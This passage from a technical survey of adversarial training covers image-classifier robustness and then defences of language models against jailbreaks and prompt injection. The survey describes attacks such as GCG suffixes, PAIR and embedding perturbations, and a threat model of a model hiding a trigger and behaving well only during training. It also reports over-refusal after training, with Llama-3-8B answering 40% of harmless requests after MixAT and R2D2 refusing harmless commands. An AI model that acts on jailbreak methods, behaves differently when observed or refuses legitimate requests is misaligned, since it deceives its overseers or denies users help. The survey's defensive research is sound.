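DPLS gains between 1.1 and 2.2 points, while uniform smoothing has almost no effect. The gain therefore depends on which images get softer labels. On CIFAR-10, DPLS with PGD training lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Using the same scores to reduce each image's weight in the loss, without softening its label, gave 53.2% robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

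On CIFAR-10, the DPLS networks were more robust under RayS as well as A³, by 1.0 points with PGD training and 1.3 with TRADES. RayS uses only the network's final decisions, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. On house numbers, though, DPLS appeared to gain 23.7 points when tested with PGD but gained only 6.8 under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the PGD result looks like gradient masking.

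During training, DPLS lowered robust accuracy on the training images but raised it on test images. ReBAT showed the same pattern, which suggests that both methods restrain how closely the model fits its training data. Adding weight averaging to DPLS in a longer run raised accuracy under A³ from 54.0% to 55.9%, so DPLS and weight averaging seem to help in different ways.

Liu and colleagues had tried similar ideas in a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's alteration from one epoch to the next. Weighting each image by the network's confidence in its correct class raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5% to 46.2%. Mixing each label with a running average of the network's own predictions raised it to 51.2%. When Lee and colleagues ran the two methods in standard adversarial training, mixing the labels still raised accuracy under A³ by about a point, but the weighting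 reduced robust accuracy from 51.8% to 21.9%. This may be because images the network has not learned yet get little weight, so it never learns them.

### Giving vulnerable images more weight

Other methods do the opposite and concentrate on the images that attacks fool most easily. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which counts the PGD steps κ needed to fool the network, up to a maximum T, and multiplies the image's loss by

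½ · (1 + tanh(5 · (1 − 2κ/T)))

With T = 10, an image misclassified after three attack steps has a weight of 0.98, one misclassified after five has 0.5, and one still classified correctly after all ten has 0.00005. The reasoning is that when the learning rate drops, many images suddenly become safe and, without these weights, could outweigh the few that are still vulnerable.

MART and a newer method, ARoW, instead weight the robustness loss of TRADES for each example. MART multiplies it by 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. ARoW, from Yang, Kong and Kim's *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, multiplies it by 2 · (1 − p(y|x′)), where x′ is the attacked image. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.8 to 0.3, the factor is 0.2 in MART and 1.4 in ARoW.

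Yang and colleagues compared these methods on a wide residual network, using weight averaging throughout. The results are averages of three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 87.0% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 28.7% |
| TRADES | 85.9% | 56.8% | 54.3% | 29.1% |
| GAIRAT | 85.4% | 67.3% | 46.4% | 24.2% |
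| MART | 83.2% | 57.8% | 51.8% | 29.7% |
| ARoW | 87.7% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 30.4% |

On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT scores almost ten points higher than standard training under PGD but more than seven points lower under AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) exposed the weakness with an attack that multiplies the network's raw outputs by a constant before computing the loss. If this attack succeeds more often than ordinary PGD, the robustness measured under PGD came partly from gradient masking. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tried constants up to 100 and found that the robust accuracy of GAIRAT and of MAIL, another reweighting method, tended to fall as the constant grew.

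MART's gain under PGD also disappears under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, though it keeps a small gain over TRADES on CIFAR-100. ARoW keeps its gain on both datasets and has the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. ARoW uses label smoothing, but even without smoothing it reached 55.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.7% for TRADES with smoothing.

ARoW's success does not necessarily contradict the case against fitting hard images, because ARoW and GAIRAT put extra weight on different requirements. GAIRAT puts it on giving a vulnerable image its correct label, while ARoW puts it on giving the clean and attacked versions the same prediction. If the network mistakes a strange-looking dog for a cat, the first requirement pushes it to memorise the dog, but the second is met if it predicts "cat" both times. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about TRADES, where the clean prediction serves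 as an easier target for hard images.

ARoW also seems to help borderline images more than the hardest ones. Yang and colleagues grouped the test images by the probability a PGD-trained network gave the correct class under attack. For images with a probability below 0.3, ARoW classified 148 correctly under AutoAttack and MART classified 150. For those between 0.3 and 0.5, ARoW classified 865 correctly and MART 729.

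### Overfitting and small losses

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to images with a small loss rather than a large one. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 levels. Leaving out images with a small loss from the start of training prevented overfitting, but removing images with a large loss just before overfitting usually starts did not. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate had dropped.

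Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring loss at different times. Suppose an image has a loss of 2 for the first 100 epochs and 0.2 for the next 100. Its average loss is 1.1, which could make it one of the hardest images by Liu and colleagues' score, but Yu and colleagues would count it as a small-loss image at epoch 150. The other two groups describe images whose loss falls late as hard images being memorised. Ignoring an image once its loss is small also stops the network from fitting it further.

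Lee and colleagues' results suggest that hard images are only part of the problem, which would help explain why removing large-loss images failed. With PGD training on all the images, robust accuracy peaked at 51.8% and ended at 46.1%. Without the hardest tenth, the peak was 52.6%, when the images were removed at epoch 90, and the final accuracy was 48.8%, when they were removed at the start. Overfitting was milder but did not disappear, so the network probably also fits moderately difficult images too closely.

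Yu and colleagues' remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps every image but intervenes when an image's loss falls below a threshold, either by rescaling the loss or by shifting the network's weights to raise it. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) examined the weight-shifting version at epoch 200. The average probability of the correct class on training images was only about 0.4, and 20% of the images had a loss below 0.5, compared with more than 40% in standard training. Like DPLS, MLCAT fits the training data less closely.

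### Easy examples and an easy objective

An objective is easy to optimise if training gets close to its minimum. This is different from an example being easy to fit, which means the network can learn it from features shared with other examples. The networks trained on the hardest images had plenty of time to fit them and still failed on new ones. A better optimiser would not have helped, because even a model that solved that training problem well would not have been robust.

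Softening the labels changes which solution minimises the training loss. With λ = 0.5 and ten classes, the hardest image's target gives 0.5 to the correct class and about 0.056 to each of the others. The lowest possible cross-entropy for that image is then 1.79, compared with zero for an ordinary label, so DPLS leaves the network with a higher loss even though its targets are less demanding.

Wu and colleagues' claim is about the objective, so evidence that some images are not worth fitting does not refute it. But an easier robustness loss might also let the network memorise hard images sooner. Measuring robust accuracy separately on easy and hard training images would show whether this happens.

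MER might work better if its entropy reward grew with an image's difficulty. It currently rewards uncertainty equally on every image, much as uniform smoothing does, and Lee and colleagues found that uniform smoothing barely helped while proportional smoothing did. If the change improved MER, that would be evidence that MER's gains come from restrained fitting rather than easier optimisation.

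## Is the limit optimisation, or data and capacity?

Fitting hard images less closely avoids some harm, but it does not teach a network to classify them robustly. Some researchers think that would take more data and larger networks. In their view, networks already fit their training attacks well enough, so making optimisation easier does not address what limits robustness.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network against PGD on CIFAR-10. The network fully fitted the attacked training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Better optimisation could hardly have improved the training fit. With TRADES, there is more room to improve it. In Cheng and colleagues' TRADES run, robust accuracy was about 86% on training images and 50% on test images. The 14-point shortfall on training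 images is still much smaller than the roughly 35-point drop from training to test.

When a network cannot fit the attacks at all, as with Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks, the limit is optimisation or capacity. Liu and colleagues' narrow networks failed to learn with a constant perturbation budget but learned when the budget rose gradually, so they had enough capacity and the limit was optimisation.

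### How many examples robustness needs

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues compared it with and without an attacker in a simple model with two classes, where each input is

x = y · θ + σ · z

The label y is +1 or −1, z is standard Gaussian noise, and θ is a fixed vector of length √d, where d is the number of coordinates. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, using w = y·x as the classifier's weights.

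If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, averaging y·x over n examples gives 99% robust accuracy when n is at least a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm achieves robust accuracy appreciably better than guessing.

For example, let d be 10,000, every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and σ be 5. After one example, each weight contains a signal of size 1 and noise of typical size 5. The score of a new input, multiplied by its label, averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. An attack lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear example in the first section. The noise makes ‖w‖₁ about 40,700. An attack with ε = 0.25 therefore lowers the score by about 10,200 and fools the classifier on roughly half of all inputs. Averaging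 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight to 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,900, and the classifier is almost always right again.

The failure in this example has nothing to do with optimisation. It comes from noise that a single example leaves in the weights.

How much extra data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, much like the pixels of a handwritten digit. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but not if each coordinate is rounded back to +1 or −1 before classifying. CIFAR-10 fits neither model, so the theorems do not give the number of photographs needed for a robust CIFAR-10 classifier.

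### Generated images

When Rice and colleagues tested remedies for robust overfitting, only extra unlabelled images improved on early stopping, and only at some epochs. More recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images and mixed its output with the originals. They trained a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, with TRADES and kept the number of updates the same throughout. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

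| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Training with half a million generated images was enough to eliminate robust overfitting. As the number of generated images grew, training accuracy fell while test accuracy rose, so the gain did not come from fitting the training set more closely.

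Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off after 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity. With a million images, a larger network, WRN-70-16, reached 65.5%, compared with 63.4% for the smaller one. But the length of training also matters. At 35,000 generated images per epoch, 400 epochs use about 14 million, so most of the 50 million never reach the network. With 20 million images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.6% to 53.1%. Faster optimisation could therefore be valuable when there is plenty of data, even if it is of little use otherwise.

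The success of generated images also complicates the claim that data is the limit. The diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs, and Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including one that first trains an image generator. The nine-point gain from a million generated images therefore shows that ordinary adversarial training had not used all the information in CIFAR-10. Part of the shortfall came from the training method, although the gain did not come from making the loss easier to optimise.

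### The scaling study and the current record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the test loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The best use of extra compute is to increase N and D at about the same rate: with 100 times the compute, each should grow about tenfold.

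By this standard, the previous record holder, a 267-million-parameter network from Wang and colleagues, was too large for the number of images it trained on. It had 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a 79-million-parameter network trained with the same compute reached 71.6%. A larger run, which trained a WRN-94-16 on 300 million different generated images, reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images.

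*Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still gives this result, rounded to 74%, as the best on CIFAR-10. It is the record for training alone, but *MeanSparse* (2024) reports higher AutoAttack accuracy for leading networks, including WRN-94-16, after removing small variations in their features once they are trained.

The fitted curve levels off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best run used. But they trained all their networks with much the same method, so a better method could change the curve.

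The benchmark may explain the ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. From their answers, the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The sample of people is tiny, but the result suggests that training should not aim to remove some of the remaining errors, because the attacked images no longer clearly show their original class.

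### Compared with easier losses

The table compares these gains with those from FAIT and MER. All accuracies are under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIT instead of TRADES | ResNet-18 | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| MER added to TRADES | ResNet-18 | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| 1 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 54.4% | 63.4% |
| Larger network, 1 million generated images | WRN-70-16 instead of WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 65.5% |
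| Six times as many epochs, 20 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 63.7% | 67.3% |

These approaches need very different amounts of compute. FAIT and MER add little computation to training, whereas WRN-70-16 has about seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10. Using the million generated images did not increase the number of updates, but it required training a diffusion model and generating five million images to select from. A loss that is easier to optimise could still be worthwhile for a developer with a small network and a small budget.

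It is also unclear whether the gains from a better loss and from more data add up. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results in which the redesigned KL loss of Cui and colleagues raised accuracy from 55.3% to 57.2% without generated images, but only from 67.3% to 67.8% with 20 million of them. The two comparisons use different networks, but a smaller gain with generated images would be expected if the loss worked mainly by limiting overfitting, which the extra images had already eliminated.

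Huang and colleagues' method, which trains the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model, shows the same pattern. It added 2.4 points without generated images and 0.6 with 20 million. With 50 million, a vision transformer trained this way reached 72.0%, still below Bartoldson and colleagues' record.

### Attacked images become harder to learn

The training attacks change along with the network, and this may increase the need for data. Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, a University of Ottawa thesis, tested this as follows:

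1. take the network from some epoch of adversarial training and use it to attack every training and test image;
2. train a new network on the attacked training images in the ordinary way, with no further attacks, until it makes no errors on them;
3. measure its errors on the attacked test images.

On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error was 4.1% with clean images, 6.1% when the attacking network had random weights, and 24.9% when the attacks came from epoch 200 of adversarial training. Every new network fitted its training set perfectly, so poor optimisation cannot explain the differences.

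The error rose most sharply between epochs 80 and 120, when robust overfitting also began. The thesis gives the error at epoch 80 as 11.4% in one experiment and 3.6% in another, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. On handwritten digits, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low throughout.

Tian explains the change by local dispersion, a measure of how differently the attack treats two almost identical images:

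γ(x, y) = E‖Q(x + ρ, y) − Q(x + ρ′, y)‖²

Here Q gives the attacked image, and ρ and ρ′ are small, independent random shifts. If the shifts make the attack move 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values from one limit of an 8-level budget to the other, γ is about 0.2. This resembles the switching attacks in the stability bounds, except that a change in the image causes the switch. A training image and a similar test image can then end up further apart after the attack, so learning one helps less with the other.

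With m training images, the expected value of the largest gap between training and test loss is at most

(2/√m) · (β√γ̄ + β√d·ε + B)

where γ̄ is the average dispersion, β limits how fast the loss can change with the image and B is the largest possible loss. Dispersion did increase during adversarial training, but the bound cannot explain how much the error grew. With the smallest shifts that Tian tried, γ̄ stayed between about 0.1 and 0.25, so √γ̄ rose by less than 0.2, while √d·ε was constant at 1.74. The bound therefore grew by less than a tenth while the error roughly quadrupled. The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem, although it does not establish that the harder images cause robust overfitting.

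A loss that is easier to optimise would not necessarily make the attacked images easier to learn from. More data should help, because the bound shrinks as the number of training examples, m, grows. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the new networks' errors.

### The law of robustness

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reviews the law of robustness, a 2021 theorem by Bubeck and Sellke about model capacity. Under the theorem, for certain well-behaved data, a model needs on the order of n·d parameters to fit n noisy d-dimensional examples smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant. For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million, between the 11 million parameters of a ResNet-18 and the 267 million of WRN-70-16. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and photographs vary in far fewer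 independent ways than they have pixels.

More and colleagues connect the law to robustness on new data. They use the squared loss, part of which, σ², comes from label noise that no model can predict. If a model has clean training loss R and Lipschitz constant L, and the attack can move an input by a distance ρ, the gap between its robust loss on new data and on training data is at least

σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

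Suppose σ² is 0.10, Lρ is 0.05 and R is 0.02. The gap is then at least 0.063. If better optimisation reduces R to zero, the gap is at least 0.098. Once a smooth model fits the noise, some of its progress in training cannot carry over to new data, though its loss on new data need not rise. CIFAR-10's original labels contain little noise, but training attacks may add some. In Bartoldson and colleagues' preliminary results, these attacks also produced images that no longer fitted their labels.

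The paper is purely theoretical, and its general lower bound on L is weak for images because it grows like n^(1/d), which is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10. A sharper version for models with small errors depends on the attack's size but not on the number of parameters. The results from More and colleagues are therefore a reason to be wary of fitting noise, but the new bounds alone do not support using larger networks.

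### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look beyond the neighbourhood of the training images. They consider all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and adjust it until the network is confident enough. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using

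(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the variances along independent directions. Equal variance in three directions gives 3, while variances of 9 and 1 in two directions give only 1.2.

On CIFAR-10, this dimension was about 3,060 for a standard network, out of a possible 3,072. It was about 250 for the most robust networks and 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower dimension. The proposed explanation is that if a network's "cat" images extend in almost every direction, one of them is likely to be close to any photograph of a dog. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, hence the name "exponential misalignment".

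If low dimension is necessary for robustness, an optimiser that only reduces the loss around the training images may leave most of the problem unsolved. But the evidence is a correlation, and the measure has weaknesses. Halving a network's log-odds would shrink the set of images above 90% confidence without changing any decision. The sampling method also favours high dimensions in vulnerable networks, because if a tiny change to random noise is enough to reach that confidence, the samples remain almost pure noise and vary in nearly every direction. The dimension measurement is therefore not independent of the distance from random images, which Salvatore and colleagues find is greater when the dimension is low.

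### Could data and size make optimisation easier?

Defenders of easier optimisation can reply that extra data and larger networks may help partly by making the training problem easier. Large networks often reach almost zero training error with ordinary optimisers. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Wang and colleagues selected for ease of classification when they built their set of a million images, keeping the 20% in each class that a standard classifier scored highest. However, five million unselected images gave slightly better results (64.1% compared with 63.4%), so the selection was not essential.

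Wang and colleagues' results offer the defenders some support on another point. They trained with a million generated images and saw no robust overfitting, yet accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 63.0% and 63.4% as λ rose from 3 to 8, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The plateau that led Wu and colleagues to suspect an optimisation problem can therefore occur without robust overfitting, though it could still reflect a real conflict between accuracy and robustness.

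To separate the effects, a researcher could train on a stream of generated images and use each image only once. The network then cannot memorise individual images, so its loss on the next batch measures how well it has learned the generator's images in general. If FAIT or MER eases optimisation, it should lower the ordinary TRADES loss on these new images after the same number of updates. The researcher could then keep the number of updates fixed and use fewer different images, so that each one recurs more often. A gain that appeared only when images recurred would suggest that the method helps by limiting how closely the network fits individual training images.

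A small network may fail because it cannot represent a robust solution or because training does not find one, so capacity needs another test. A researcher could train a large robust network, transfer its behaviour to a small one, and compare that small network with an identical one trained directly on the same images. If the network trained by transfer were more robust under AutoAttack, direct training must have missed a solution that the small network could represent. If it were not, the result would be less conclusive, because the transfer could have failed.

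## Do easier attacks in training protect language models?

Attacks on images can follow the gradient because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker cannot change a token slightly. To train a language model against attacks, a developer must either search for harmful text, which is slow, or give the attacker an easier problem.

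### Why text attacks need a search

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a reply the model would normally refuse to give. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads on behalf of an honest user. Most published work on adversarial training of language models deals with jailbreaks.

The attacker usually wants a particular reply and looks for the text that makes it most probable. If the attacker can add 20 tokens to a prompt and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions. The attacker can use the gradient to choose which tokens to try, but the gradient is only reliable for small changes and replacing a token is a large one, so the attacker has to run the model on each candidate to see whether it helps. GCG, a widely used attack, builds a suffix in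 this way. In PAIR, another common attack, one language model repeatedly rewrites the request using feedback on the target's replies.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much computation this search takes during training. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needed about 2,570 passes through the model for each attack, even with shortcuts. Their attack needed 20, and R2D2 took 299 times as much computation as one of their training runs.

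Xhonneux and colleagues saved this computation by attacking embeddings instead of text. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model converts a token into. A continuous attack adds a small change to each embedding, so PGD works again. They took ten steps and capped the change at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model.

Continuous attacks make the inner problem easier by replacing it with a different one. The altered embeddings usually match no token, so nobody could type them. The budget also excludes most text attacks. Swapping one embedding of average length for another at right angles to it is a change of 1.41 times that length, or 28 times a budget of 5% of that length. Adding a suffix is also outside the allowed set, because the continuous attack changes only the embeddings of existing tokens. Even perfect training against continuous attacks would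 therefore guarantee no protection against text attacks, and only experiments can establish whether the protection carries over.

### The argument for attacking hidden layers

Latent adversarial training alters activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next deeper inside the network. One motivation is the fear that a model might behave well in training because it recognises that it is being trained, then behave badly once people use it. Ordinary adversarial training would have to find an input that fools the model into showing the bad behaviour.

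In an extreme case, a model might misbehave only when it reads the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. No search would find that input. But the network must have some internal signal that the factors are present, and an attacker who can edit its hidden layers could switch that signal on directly. Training against this attack would teach the model to behave well even when the signal is on.

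An attacker that can freely edit the activations in the last layer can force the model to produce any word, and training against that teaches the model nothing useful. Proponents therefore suggest keeping the attacker out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. They also want the attacker to be a simple procedure, since another large model might have goals of its own. They think training must start before the model learns to deceive.

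However, a cap on each change would stop the attacker from switching on the signal directly if the signal is a single activation that is normally tiny and becomes enormous when the factors appear. Finding small changes in earlier layers that switch it on might be as hard as factoring the number. Limiting the total change instead would help, because the attacker could then make one large change or many small ones. The method also assumes that bad behaviour appears gradually as activations change, which may not hold for more capable models.

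Another objection is that training might hide the signal from the attacker instead of removing the behaviour, which would be a form of gradient masking. The training loss would then fall just as it would if the model had become safe. Defenders reply that a model has little control over its own activations. That only partly answers the objection, because gradient descent could hide the signal without such control.

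### Early experiments with hidden layers

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on an image classifier, a text classifier and the chat model Llama-2-7B. They first planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model produce a chosen output. They then trained the models further on data without the triggers, using random changes to a hidden layer, attacks on the input or attacks on a hidden layer.

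Each method's score reflects the best combinations of clean and robust performance it reached. On images, training against hidden-layer attacks improved this score 68% more than training against input attacks did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for trojans triggered by a patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of an image, and about 1% on text classification.

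The results for Llama-2 were mixed. Training with hidden-layer attacks helped it unlearn harmful text in one dataset but made little difference in another. Casper and colleagues planted the same trojans in both experiments, yet hidden-layer attacks removed them better in one and embedding attacks in the other. With some settings, all three methods entrenched a trojan further.

In the text experiments, the "input" attacks altered embeddings, so Casper and colleagues were comparing two continuous attacks. They did not train on text attacks or test jailbreaks. They also chose the hidden layer after trying several, an advantage that input attacks did not have. They found the method sensitive to this choice and had no principled way to set the perturbation budget.

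### Continuous attacks and jailbreaks

Xhonneux and colleagues did test jailbreaks. Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

Here x is a harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ a harmful reply. The attack δ makes ŷ as likely as possible. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations, where y_u is a good reply to x_u. Without it, the model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, much as an image network can reduce its robustness loss to zero by giving every image the same output.

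Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the new model p with the original model p₀:

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β controls how far the new model's preference for the refusal should move from the original model's. The original model receives the request without the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that, in a related setting, training became unstable if the original model received the attack too. Leaving the attack out of the original model's input later became important in work on prompt injection as well.

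They trained five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts. Robustness to text attacks generally improved, and one CAPO model resisted all three attacks on every request. A small model called Gemma became no more robust when they repeated CAPO without attacks, so the gain came from the continuous attacks, not the extra training on refusals. Training with one-step attacks protected Gemma about as well as training with ten-step attacks, though it harmed the model's ordinary abilities slightly more, so catastrophic overfitting does not seem to have been a problem.

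Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. However, for a correlation that high, their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only about four models, so the result is weak evidence that continuous attacks can stand in for text attacks in general.

The models also overfit to the style of the training requests. They tended to refuse requests phrased as commands but answer the same requests when worded politely, whether or not the requests were harmful. R2D2 had this problem too, and it refused many harmless commands. A test using only the original wording would not detect this overfitting.

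### Starting from a text attack

*MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of attack. In half of the training batches, it replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase and runs a continuous attack on the paraphrase's embeddings. In the other half, it attacks the original request. Paraphrasing can start the attack far from the original text, and gradient steps then adjust the embeddings from there.

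The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets a harmful reply. The table gives this rate for Zephyr-7B on 40 requests. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one of seven methods succeeded, including simply asking. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered:

| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
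|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT (continuous) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases or continuous | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

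Training on one kind of text attack protected poorly against others. R2D2 stopped GCG completely but not paraphrases, while training on paraphrases stopped paraphrases but not GCG. Training only on continuous attacks also left models vulnerable to some attacks, and averaging results over separate attacks would partly hide this. Each attack exploits different weaknesses, just as the components of AutoAttack often fool an image network on different images.

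Most of the improvement comes from using paraphrases and continuous attacks in separate batches. Running the continuous attack on the paraphrase reduced the worst-case rate further, from 22.5% to 15.0%, but that is a difference of only three requests out of 40. On Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%, a difference of five requests.

MixAT can make a model refuse too much. Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the harmless requests before MixAT training and 40% afterwards. Another version of Llama-3-8B, which its developers had trained with targeted hidden-layer attacks, answered 63.6% of the harmless requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 40% of the harmful ones.

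Some of these results are hard to reproduce. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* tested released versions of both and found 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Both teams used 40 requests from the same benchmark, so the way they ran PAIR probably made a large difference.

It also helped to compute the training attacks on the current model. Computing them all on the original model instead raised the worst-case rate on Llama-3-8B from 25.0% to 52.5%. Recomputing attacks during training is practical when most of the work consists of gradient steps. Training Zephyr with MixAT took about two hours on one GPU, but 16 hours when a tenth of the examples used GCG suffixes.

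### Short suffixes and long ones

Another way to save computation is to search for shorter attacks. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that a model can learn to resist suffixes of length M from training suffixes with a length of about √M. It proves a bound on the loss under attack that grows with

√M_test / M_train

where M_test and M_train are the lengths of the test and training suffixes. Training on 10 tokens and testing on 100 gives a ratio of 1, and so does training on 20 and testing on 400. Doubling the training length therefore covers test suffixes four times as long.

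The theorem applies to linear transformers, which are simplified models, and leaves out constant factors, so it does not give a specific number of tokens. In experiments on real language models, attack success also rose clearly with this ratio. A shorter suffix gives the attacker fewer options, as a smaller perturbation budget does for images, but the attacker can still search those options thoroughly. The result covers only suffixes, and the R2D2 figures suggest that training on suffixes does little to protect against paraphrases.

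### A theory of embedding attacks

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) ask why training on perturbed embeddings should help against text attacks. They study a linear transformer whose prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem and one unsolved example. The model must infer the rule from the solved examples. A matrix W turns each input into an embedding.

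During training, an attacker moves the embedding of each solved example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the test loss under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of W after training, and σ_min is the smallest. They measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions. If the singular values are 1 and 2, the fraction Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) is 17 without a training attack, 8.5 with ε = 1 and 1 with ε = 2. So a larger attack on the embeddings in training lowers the bound for attacks on the inputs.

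The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, the weights start in a special symmetric form, and the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Fu and Wang also replace the true training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly. A larger ε lowers the bound only if the singular values, which training also determines, do not grow to compensate.

A smaller bound on the loss under attack does not guarantee a useful model, either. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, W = 1 and many solved examples, Fu and Wang's formula multiplies the correct prediction by 1/(1 + ε²). If the right answer is 4, the model predicts 2 when ε is 1 and 0.4 when ε is 3. As ε grows further, every prediction approaches zero. In that limit, no attack can change the model's answer, but the model is as useless as a chatbot that always refuses. The bound's O(1) term includes the resulting error.

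The bound is smallest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on their variance to CAT. They call the new method ER-CAT and tested it on six models. The table shows GCG's success rate and an automatic measure of how often the model's ordinary replies beat those of a reference model:

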